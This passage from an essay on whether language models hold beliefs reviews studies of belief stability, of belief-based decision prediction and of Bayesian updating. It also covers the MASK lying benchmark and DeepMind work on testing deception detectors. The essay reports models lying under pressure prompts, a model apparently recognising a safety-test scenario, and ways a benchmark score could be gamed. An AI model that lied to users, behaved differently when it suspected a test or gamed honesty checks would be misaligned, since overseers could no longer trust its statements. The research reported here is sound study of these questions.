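*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* gives the clearest example of a model without a view. Researchers told models to choose a secret target, as in the game of twenty questions, and answer yes or no to a player's guesses. The answers didn't stay consistent with one target unless the researchers wrote the target into the context. The natural explanation is that the models never chose one. The result doesn't apply to McKinley's death, which the model learned about in training and doesn't have to choose. It may well apply to some of the moral dilemmas in Geng and colleagues' experiments, because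 a model that makes up an opinion on the spot has little basis for keeping it when the debate begins.

### The comparison with people

People also change their beliefs more readily under social pressure than when a question is reworded, but they often err in the opposite direction from models. EMSNow's *Google study shows LLMs abandon correct answers under pressure* reports that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, whereas people tend to favour information that supports what they already think. Sokol and colleagues cite psychological work on how people protect their central beliefs by rationalising. This stubbornness is not a sign of good reasoning, so if models lack it, that difference does not necessarily make them worse believers.

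Models might still be worse than people at handling sceptical arguments. Most students who read Descartes can't refute him, but they still believe that they have hands. Sokol and colleagues observe that no model did this when it gave way, but a model that kept its claim while conceding the argument wouldn't have counted as giving way. The argument that persuaded GPT-5.2 was also bad. Its main premise was that everything the model says comes from training text it can't verify. The model can't independently verify that premise either, so the argument gives it no reason to doubt Apollo while keeping the premise. A tired person might also accept the argument. Nobody has tested people with the same script, and Sokol and colleagues say in the revised version of their paper that it therefore doesn't establish any difference between people and models.

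### How much stability belief requires

Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a model only if its answers are regular enough for those attributions to predict them. The model can still give in to pressure often, as long as it does so predictably. For example, "GPT-5-mini believes that the Earth is round, but will say otherwise to a user who demands its trust" is a usable interpretation. Random changes would be a bigger problem, because no combination of beliefs and desires would predict them.

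Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel ask for more. His fifth condition for belief* requires the dispositions to be fairly stable unless there is new evidence, and neither friendship nor general scepticism is evidence about Spain. But he allows excuses. A failure that appears only after a dozen turns of emotional blackmail might be excused because it occurs in a very narrow range of situations, while changing the answer at the first challenge would be much harder to excuse.

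Functionalists and representationalists look for stability in the internal state, which might stay the same while the words change. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. If a model says that the Earth is flat, we can't tell from the transcript whether the state has changed or has only stopped controlling the answer. Sokol and colleagues suggest that future work should check whether the internal representation changes when a model gives in to pressure.

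If a model reverses its answer after a debate, that is a change of mind if the believer is the instance in that conversation, but a sign of incoherence if the believer is the model as a whole.

None of these accounts requires a belief to survive every argument. Sokol and colleagues use a modest notion of belief, which requires a model to consistently assert a proposition, justify it and draw the right inferences from it. Their tests go further and check whether any of those beliefs are core beliefs, meaning ones the model treats as beyond dispute. A model could have thousands of ordinary beliefs and no core ones. Most people don't hold McKinley's assassination as a core belief either, and a single well-sourced newspaper story might change their minds about it.

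## Whether an attributed belief predicts new decisions

A model could stick to its answer about McKinley under any amount of pressure and still ignore that answer whenever it made a decision. Functionalists expect a belief to guide decisions, and interpretationists expect an observer who knows the belief to be able to predict those decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder test whether a language model's degrees of belief predict its decisions.

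McKinley's assassination is too well known for this purpose. A model's degree of belief in it should be close to 1, so the model will act as if it happened in nearly every decision that depends on it. Smolin and Wilder therefore chose questions whose answers are uncertain, and asked about many cases of each kind.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The cases came from three domains, with 500 cases in each domain and 16 prompts about each case. In the first, models read the profile of a real patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf and vote that player out. In the third, they read a description of a social science experiment and forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

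Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely something is, for example that the patient has the disease. The model answers with a number, with a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing one of five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gives no further guidance. The remaining 12 use three framings, with four versions of each:

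- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not.

These three prompts are equivalent for someone who cares only about the average result. If a winning bet gains r points and a losing bet loses one, betting breaks even when rp = 1 − p, where p is the probability of winning, so the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A functionalist should like this design because the patient stays the same while the instructions change the model's assigned goal.

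Smolin and Wilder then suppose that, for each case, the model has a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They can't observe z, so they use some of the cases to estimate how it relates to each kind of answer. For the held-back cases, they infer z from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest. For example, they predict all 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, or those three answers from the 13 decisions.

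### Why the link has to be simple

If z could be related to the answers in any way, a single number could reproduce any behaviour. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can form 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns. Someone could number the patterns and let z = 0.0417 stand for pattern 417. This z would reproduce every decision, but it wouldn't be a degree of belief in anything. Wilder similarly writes on his Substack that any behaviour can be rationalised by sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. An observer therefore needs some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs affect its actions.

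Smolin and Wilder require the link to be monotone, meaning that a higher z always makes the model more likely to screen the patient. A model that screened patients at 20 and 60 per cent but not at 40 would break this rule, and it is hard to think of a sensible preference that would explain it. Smolin and Wilder also require the model's stated probability for a case to equal z on average. Each decision prompt then has only two adjustable quantities, which set the threshold and how sharply the model's choices change around it. More flexible links, and a version with two hidden numbers per case, gave nearly identical predictions, so the simple version doesn't seem to miss much that they could capture.

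### A worked example

When a prompt implies a threshold τ, Smolin and Wilder can use one formula for all three framings:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of its odds. The number α measures the model's general readiness to act, and β measures how strongly it responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold.

Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is z = 0.6, and the instructions imply a threshold of τ = 1/3. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the belief and 0.5 for the threshold. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their odds, so the bracket is ln(1.5/0.5) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If α = 0 and β = 2, the logit of acting is about 2.20, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance that the model screens the patient. If z were 1/3, the chance would be 50 per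 cent.

If the prompt instead offers the equivalent bet, the formula again predicts a 90 per cent chance of accepting. But the model may respond more cautiously to bets, as though the threshold were 1/2. The odds at that threshold are 1, so the ratio of the two odds falls from 3 to 1.5. The odds of accepting are then 1.5² = 2.25, which is a chance of only 69 per cent. The framing accounts for the whole difference, since the degree of belief has not changed.

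An observer who has seen this model consider many bets can learn its unusual threshold and adjust predictions for it, but one who has seen only the other two framings will expect the model to accept more bets than it does. Decisions are therefore much harder to predict in a framing the observer hasn't seen.

### What the predictions got right

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Their main measure is concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different model answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The figures were much lower for weaker models and broadly followed general ability.

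Concordance measures only the order of the cases. A model that bet only when the probability of illness was far higher than necessary could still score 1, as long as it was always more likely to bet on patients to whom it gave a higher probability. In more demanding tests with unfamiliar prompts, Smolin and Wilder fitted the shared formula to two framings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all pairs in the right order and accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. So an observer who knew how one of these models treated kidney patients and forecast experiments could predict fairly well whom it would vote out in Werewolf. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy.

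GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions changed close to the thresholds that the prompts implied, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B changed further from them. Weaker models also often showed a framing effect, needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under another description. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this reasonable. They suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, though perhaps not exact probabilities. A person can similarly think rain is more likely than snow without assigning a probability to either.

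For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measure predictive power as the improvement over guessing, which has a concordance of 0.50. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 per cent. So asking a strong model how likely something is seems to be a good way to predict what it will do about it, at least on questions like these.

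Smolin and Wilder also examined how much a degree of belief depends on the reasoning that comes before it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities within a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. In a game of Werewolf, for instance, one piece might treat a player's early accusation as a trick and lead to probabilities around 70 per cent, while another might treat it as honest and lead to probabilities around 40 per cent.

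Different instances of one model can therefore reach different degrees of belief about the same case, although answers from one line of reasoning still helped predict answers from another. Neither of the two models was the strongest in the study, so the beliefs of stronger models may depend less on the line of reasoning.

### Faulty updating and contrary bets

Other experiments have produced much worse results. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave models part of a patient's record and measured the probability they assigned to diabetes. The researchers then revealed the rest of the record and measured the probability again. They also asked the models how likely the new evidence would be with diabetes and without it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, uses these answers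 and the first probability to calculate what the second should be. Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent and treats the new evidence as three times as likely with diabetes as without it. The odds of 3 to 7 should become 9 to 7, a probability of about 56 per cent.

All seven models missed their own targets, with typical gaps ranging from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures give extra weight to large errors; the average differences reported in the abstract are up to 30 per cent. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability was also a worse guide to the real diagnosis than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

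In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent chance when the market gives it 60 should bet that the event will happen. No model chose the side that matched its stated belief more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they seem to have understood the task.

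The models' bets agreed closely when the researchers changed the goal that the bets were meant to serve, so something steady other than the models' stated probabilities was guiding them. The prompt stressed that the market was fair, and a model that believed this might adopt the market's probability as its own. It would then have no reason to prefer either side, which could explain bets with no consistent direction but not the close agreement.

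Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence, measuring how far each departed from Bayes' theorem. They call this departure the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Yet the rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. If a model greatly overestimates how often diabetics have a certain glucose reading, applying Bayes' theorem exactly will carry that error into its conclusion, and a rough rule may lead to a smaller error. So although departing from the theorem is a sign of inconsistency, it needn't make a model's decisions worse.

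### Models that reveal more in their choices than in their reports

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder kind of mismatch. The researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the patient as having or not having the condition, or to defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children.

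If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the patient's condition, its choice shouldn't tell an observer anything more about that condition. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill and diagnoses twenty of them as ill. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the model's choices reflect information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found such extra information for every model on every task. Knowing the choice reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, but only 5 or 6 per cent for the others, and some of those smaller figures can't be clearly distinguished from zero.

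Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations of model setting and task, and clearly didn't in one. They prove that if an agent passes both tests, its behaviour on the cases tested is indistinguishable from that of an approximately rational agent that really holds the stated belief. They don't need to know what the agent wants, but they assume that its preferences depend only on its action and the patient's true condition. They point out that a clever enough deceiver could also pass both tests.

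A model's stated probabilities can be inconsistent with each other even when they guide its choices. Suppose a model says that 20 per cent of a group of patients have diabetes, that half of the group exercise, and that the disease affects 10 per cent of those who exercise and 50 per cent of those who don't. The last three figures imply that 30 per cent have diabetes. Yamin and colleagues found substantial errors of this kind, and the models that did best on the decision tests didn't necessarily do best here. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' departures from the rules of probability resembled people's systematic errors, so if belief required perfectly consistent probabilities, hardly any people would have beliefs.

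Stated reasons are less reliable than stated probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness, rated low, medium or high. They used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its new choices. But the attribute that the model named as most important had the most influence in only 61.0 per cent of cases.

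Some of the mismatches occurred when no attribute clearly dominated. When one did, the model named a different one only 11 per cent of the time. But when the model's stated reason disagreed with the weights, it was the poorer guide to what the model would do. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute from the prompt. Removing the attribute picked out by the weights changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named.

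The paper describes the result as "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism, and claims only a weak, local form of it. The experiment is about the model's priorities, because the prompt already states how safe each drug is. A person who buys a car for its colour but says they chose it for its fuel economy still has beliefs about both. The result is therefore a reason to distrust models' explanations of their choices, but only weak evidence about whether models have beliefs.

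### Models, tasks or measures

The results may conflict because the studies used different models. Pal and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Smolin and Wilder found the most coherence in much newer ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more coherently, although it covers only models without posttraining. Coherence also depends on training. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, but models further trained on a narrow task often do.

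But differences between models can't explain everything. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models that Pal and colleagues tested, came closest to following Bayes' theorem, and the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also reports that models from different families and release years failed to update accurately if they didn't reason first.

The tasks differ too. Smolin and Wilder gave the models all the evidence at once and checked whether their answers fitted together, but not whether z moved by the right amount when new evidence arrived. A model could have a usable degree of belief at every moment and still revise it badly. Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in *BayesBench*, where larger models were better at gathering evidence about a hidden feature of a situation, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions about what would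 happen next.

How researchers measure belief may matter most. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, the model had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and the researchers took its degree of belief from the probabilities of those two tokens. They treated this one measurement as the belief itself, so any error in it would look like inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder prompted the model to reason before answering, and they treated each answer as an imperfect measurement of the belief.

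Pal and colleagues' results show how much this choice can matter. They tested whether models defended their more confident answers more often, scoring them from −1 for complete inconsistency to +1 for perfect consistency. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when they measured its confidence by repeated sampling, but −0.89 when they used token probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also reports that the probabilities models stated often conflicted across separate conversations, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within one. If beliefs belong to the instance in a single conversation, only incoherence within that conversation counts against attributing them.

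None of these studies used both kinds of test on the same models with the same measure, so how much each explanation contributes is unknown. The more favourable results also aren't fully independent, since Wilder co-wrote both *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and the study by Yamin and colleagues.

### What successful prediction would establish

For an interpretationist, Smolin and Wilder's results are close to direct evidence of belief. Attributing beliefs does well here by Lederman and Mahowald's criteria, because a single number predicts many decisions, including decisions of an unfamiliar kind. It also explains them through sensible preferences, such as caring more about missed disease than about unnecessary tests. The results don't establish ordinary belief, since the tasks involve one yes-or-no question and one decision at a time. They also provide little evidence about whether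 the model's degrees of belief in different propositions are consistent with each other, which is where Yamin and colleagues found errors.

A simple machine could also do well on part of the test. A hospital could program a calculator to compute each patient's risk of kidney disease and compare it with whatever threshold the prompt implied. The computed risk would then predict all the calculator's decisions perfectly, but few people would say the calculator believed anything. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator could not play Werewolf, while the same language model handles all three domains. But this reply relies on the breadth of the model's behaviour, and high concordance in any one domain adds little to it.

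Some people who study decisions use the word "belief" in a minimal sense. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* imagines a speaker whose audience rejects "belief" and then every substitute, including "representation" and "internal". In a comment below the piece, Hullman explains that "belief distribution" is the conventional name for the probabilities an agent reports in a decision problem. Capable models plainly have beliefs in that sense, and even most sceptics needn't object.

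A representationalist could accept these studies' results and still deny that the models believe anything. Smolin and Wilder infer z from the answers and don't look for it inside the network. Suppose sixteen doctors who learned from the same textbook read the same patient's file, and each answers a different one of the sixteen prompts. A single number for each patient would predict their answers fairly well, because the doctors all respond to the same facts in similar ways. But no state in any one doctor's head produces all sixteen answers. A language model might likewise work out each answer separately from the patient's profile, without any internal state that corresponds to z.

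The branching experiment doesn't rule this out. Answers that follow the same reasoning resemble one another more closely, but the model can read that reasoning in its context window each time. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, but argue that a precise description of the behaviour helps researchers look for its causes. To satisfy a representationalist, those researchers would have to edit an internal state that varies with z, as others edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board, and see the model's stated probability and its decisions shift together.

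## Rival explanations of the same stable answer

Smolin and Wilder assumed that language models have degrees of belief and tested how well those degrees predict decisions. Someone who rejects the assumption can explain stable answers in other ways. At least five explanations fit the twenty affirmations about McKinley:

- The model believes that McKinley was assassinated and wants to give accurate answers.
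- It gives whatever answer people most often write.
- Its developers rewarded this answer, and questions about McKinley's death now trigger it.
- It plays a helpful assistant who believes that McKinley was assassinated, but doesn't believe it itself.
- It says what the user seems to want, and most users seem to want the standard account.

More questions of the same sort won't help to choose between these explanations. By Bayes' theorem, an answer multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If "yes" is 99 per cent probable under both belief and common writing, that ratio is 1, and even twenty such answers leave the odds unchanged. But suppose a user begs the model to say that it was pneumonia, and the model corrects her. If this correction was 90 per cent probable under belief and 10 per cent probable under a wish to please, it multiplies the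 odds of belief over a wish to please by nine.

Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Asking how McKinley died isn't a severe test of belief, because all five explanations pass it.

### Queries that separate the explanations

Five explanations make ten pairs. The table gives a query for every pair that has one.

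| Explanations | Query | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and common writing | Can a goldfish remember something for a month? | Belief: yes. Common writing: no, only for seconds |
| Belief and trained response | Whose death might a better bodyguard have prevented: Harrison's, Taylor's or McKinley's? | Belief: McKinley's. Trained response: nothing definite |
| Common writing and trained response | Which company made you? (asked of a little-known model) | Common writing: a famous company. Trained response: its own developer |
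| Common writing and character | The goldfish query again | Common writing: only for seconds. Character: yes |
| Trained response and character | Answer as a newspaper reader in 1900. How did McKinley die? | Trained response: he was assassinated. Character: he is alive |
| Pleasing and each of the other four | I'd be so relieved if you told me McKinley died of pneumonia. | Pleasing: he did. The others: he was assassinated |
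| Belief and character | None, if the character is the usual assistant | The same answer every time |

The goldfish query uses a true proposition that people widely deny, that goldfish can remember things for months. A popular saying gives them a memory of a few seconds, so the query can help distinguish an answer that follows the facts from one that repeats what people usually write. The direct question about McKinley can't do this, because people usually write what actually happened to him. To apply the goldfish result to McKinley, the tester has to assume that the model answers both questions in the same way, but it might have a real belief about goldfish and only a stock phrase about McKinley.

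According to *The MASK Benchmark*, larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, because they repeated the misconceptions more often. The trend then reversed with still larger models. The simple explanation that models repeat what people commonly write therefore fit some answers from earlier models fairly well, but it fits stronger models poorly.

A defender of this explanation can say that the model tracks what experts write. Experts write that goldfish have good memories, so testing this version requires a different query. Suppose ten history books repeat the same wrong date for a battle, and a user pastes in the relevant pages along with soldiers' letters that establish the right date. A model that follows the experts should give the wrong date. The defender can revise the explanation again and say that the model tracks what a careful writer would say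 after reading the letters. No query separates this version from belief. But it is also hard to see what the defender is still denying, since the model would have to work out what the evidence supports to know what the careful writer would say.

Every answer a model gives depends on its training, so a trained response is a rival to belief only if it is a narrow habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. The bodyguard query is a similar test, because the model has to use the fact in a way that training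 is unlikely to have rehearsed. (Harrison and Taylor died of illness.) A set of habits covering every possible query would amount to Block's look-up machine.

Slocum and colleagues tested the false facts they had implanted more directly, by telling each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Models that had picked up the falsehood from a prompt often dropped it, but those that had learned it from tens of thousands of invented documents mostly kept it, unless it was wildly implausible. Keeping it also counts against the explanation that models say whatever pleases the user, since this user obviously wanted the falsehood dropped. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise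 a text that stated it, which fits neither belief nor a simple habit.

Characters are easiest to detect when they believe things that the model would otherwise deny. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as fifteen historical figures, including Darwin, using 300 sample answers for each. They then had it assert something in character and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended 65 per cent of the claims that were accepted at the time and still are, but only 14 per cent of those that were accepted then and have since been shown to be false, such as that light travels through the ether. When it backed down, it often stayed in character. A longer method of character training raised the 14 per cent to 62 per cent and also made the model much more likely to deny modern discoveries,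 which makes it less clear that the model is only acting.

This method doesn't work for the assistant and McKinley, because the assistant is well informed and has no mistaken view of his death. Asking the model to drop the role doesn't help either, because the assistant would answer that request too. Of the rival explanations, belief and character are therefore the two that no query can separate. If personas are themselves believers, the two don't need separating, because the assistant's belief is the one we were looking for.

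The table also doesn't rule out a subtler wish to please. The model might suppose that users who ask for a comforting falsehood would prefer the truth, and so correct them just as an honest model would. But it can only please them this way if it already has the right answer about McKinley, so on this explanation the model has a different desire but the same belief.

### How context changes what a model seems to believe

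Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to these problems through the practical problem of testing deception detectors, which are meant to reveal when an AI system is deliberately misleading people. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and those labels depend on what the system believes.

They adopt a pragmatic version of Dennett's view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps people predict what the system does. Beliefs, desires and actions form a triad, and someone who knows two of them can often guess the third. An animal usually wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so its desires are fairly easy to guess and its actions are good evidence of its beliefs. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are more words. A tester who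 reads "McKinley was assassinated" knows only the action and has to infer the belief and the desire together.

Changing the context is the usual way to test such an inference, but with language models it may also change the belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It kept claiming to be Qwen even after they said it could stop role-playing. When they had instead told it to "Pretend you are Qwen", the same remark led it to identify as Gemini again. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, and they argue that the difference between the two cases rules out mere obedience. I don't find that decisive, because an obedient model would also respond differently, since permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but not a plain statement that the model is Qwen.

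In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have recognised that the scenario was fictional. The prompt cast it as a secret service agent whose facility had suffered a breach, and the President asked whether the documents were safe. The model assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and mask of professional calm, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher.

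The same uncertainty would arise in the McKinley example if a developer told the model in its instructions that he died of pneumonia and the model then said so. The model might have accepted the claim, treated it as part of a role, or repeated it while believing otherwise, and only the last could be a lie.

### What a test of lying assumes

*The MASK Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, defines lying in terms of belief. A model lies when it states something different from what it believes and intends someone to believe the statement. A model that sincerely tells a visitor that McKinley died of pneumonia is inaccurate but honest. To distinguish lying from honest error, the test must first establish what the model believes.

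*MASK* asks the model a direct question three times without any pressure, and adds two related questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers are consistent, the test counts them as the model's belief. Otherwise, it records that the model has none. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false, such as writing publicity for a client. In the original results for ten models, the share of cases counted as lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page now includes models that avoid lying in about 96 per cent of cases.

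The McKinley model would easily pass the belief check, but so would a model that repeated what people commonly write or gave answers likely to please the user. The check shows that answers are consistent when nobody is pressing for a different one. Treating those answers as a belief assumes that the model was trying to report what it takes to be true. Calling the later statement a lie also assumes that the belief survived the pressure prompt. The designers tried to ensure this by excluding prompts that offer new evidence, but the Qwen experiment suggests that an instruction without evidence may sometimes change a belief.

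For 27 per cent of the private examples, including the secret service case, the test does not elicit the model's belief, because the prompt supplies the fact. The test assumes instead that the model believes the description of its situation in its instructions, even when it might reasonably take that description for fiction.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. If a model answers the neutral questions about its beliefs inconsistently, the test doesn't count a lie, whatever the model says under pressure. A model could therefore raise its score on these examples by answering the neutral questions at random. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that 25 to 35 per cent of responses are evasive or come from models with no settled belief.

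*The MASK Benchmark* offers two pieces of evidence that it is measuring lies. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, though they would also do so if they had absorbed more text. And when the researchers asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way meant to remove the pressure, its admissions and denials matched the test's labels 83.6 per cent of the time. This is harder to dismiss, but an admission is just another answer, and a model that tracked what people commonly write would also say that "McKinley died of pneumonia" is false. The test can still compare how readily models contradict themselves under pressure, which is useful whether or not the contradictions are lies.

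### Why the problem is easier with people

A pupil who says that McKinley was assassinated may be repeating a textbook or trying to please her teacher. People also play characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which Roberta plays a queen. Her fellow player, Callum, knows that there is a person behind the queen. He would plausibly say that Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and enjoy herself, and that she acts on beliefs about how the queen would behave.

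He can take this for granted partly because Roberta is built like him, and he knows from his own case that such creatures have beliefs, get hungry and tire of games. He can also watch what she does. If she says in character that the castle is burning and then sits down to her tea, he knows to trust her behavior over her words. Roberta also has a life outside the game. Pretending to believe something about McKinley for forty years, at home, at work and in museums, would be exhausting, and hardly anybody has a motive to do it.

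Action and continuity are matters of degree. We may know a pen friend only through her letters, and a spy may live under a false identity for years. A language model that edits a museum's records and keeps its notes from week to week gives an observer more evidence than one that answers a single question. Smith and colleagues suggest studying such systems for this reason, but warn that behaviour in realistic settings often has more possible explanations.

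Shared biology is different, because no amount of further behaviour would give a model a human brain. Whether this matters depends on one's account of belief. For an interpretationist, or a dispositionalist who leaves out experience, biology only helps us predict behaviour we haven't yet observed, and a long enough record of behaviour could replace it. Someone who thinks belief requires feeling will say that biology supplies evidence that a model's answers can't, so the difference between the pupil and the model isn't just one of degree.

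### Whether evidence from inside the network can break the tie

If two explanations predict the same answer to every query, looking inside the network is a natural way to choose between them. Goldstein and Levinstein are optimistic about this because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. Smith and colleagues report a similar argument that only internal methods can help detect deception, since a sufficiently capable deceiver would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest system by its behaviour.

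Friedman and Duede think this gets the order wrong. Suppose researchers find an internal state that is present for true sentences and absent for false ones. It may represent truth, but it may equally represent what ordinary people know or what experts widely believe, because nearly all the true sentences used to find it were also common knowledge and widely believed by experts. The common-writing explanation could therefore account for the internal state too.

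The state might also be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating a proposition as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with the rest of her case and could be true, so it looks much like a belief. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another. To find out which a model has, researchers would need to change the stakes and the evidence separately and see how the model responds.

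Friedman and Duede support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. To study how these fish deal with interference, researchers applied signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

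This is a good argument about where to begin, but it doesn't show that behavioural evidence is enough, because the rival explanations are assumed to predict the same answer to every query. A better plan would combine behavioural tests with internal readings. Researchers could start with questions whose popular answer is false, such as the one about goldfish, and look for an internal state that accompanies the true answer rather than the popular one. They could then check whether the same state is involved when the model answers about McKinley. They would still have to show that the state means the same thing in both cases. Sturgeon and colleagues found that internal readings helped predict which of a character's claims a model would defend, but only weakly.

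Researchers need a different kind of evidence to tell whether the model itself holds the belief or only plays an assistant character that does. To show that it is only playing a character, they would have to find something in the network that treats McKinley's death differently from the way the assistant does. If every character draws on a single record of how he died, and the network uses that record whenever the facts matter, it is hard to say what separate belief the model would have.

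## Whether separate beliefs can be found inside the network

If everything a model says about McKinley's death depends on one record inside the network, researchers should be able to find that record and change it without changing much else. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some neural networks contain no such records, and that if human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs.

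Ramsey and colleagues begin with an assumption they find in folk psychology, that beliefs are separate, meaningful states that can each cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call this propositional modularity. For example, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Henry needed to know something about cars, keys and refrigerators to have had that belief, much as Mrs. T needed to know something about death.

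In another of their examples, Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief caused him to draw that conclusion, even if the other would have led him to it too.

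### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that seems to rule out such facts. Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units in the middle and 1 output unit. It was trained to classify 16 propositions about animals, ten true (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false (such as "Cats have gills"). Each proposition was a string of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. A standard learning algorithm adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

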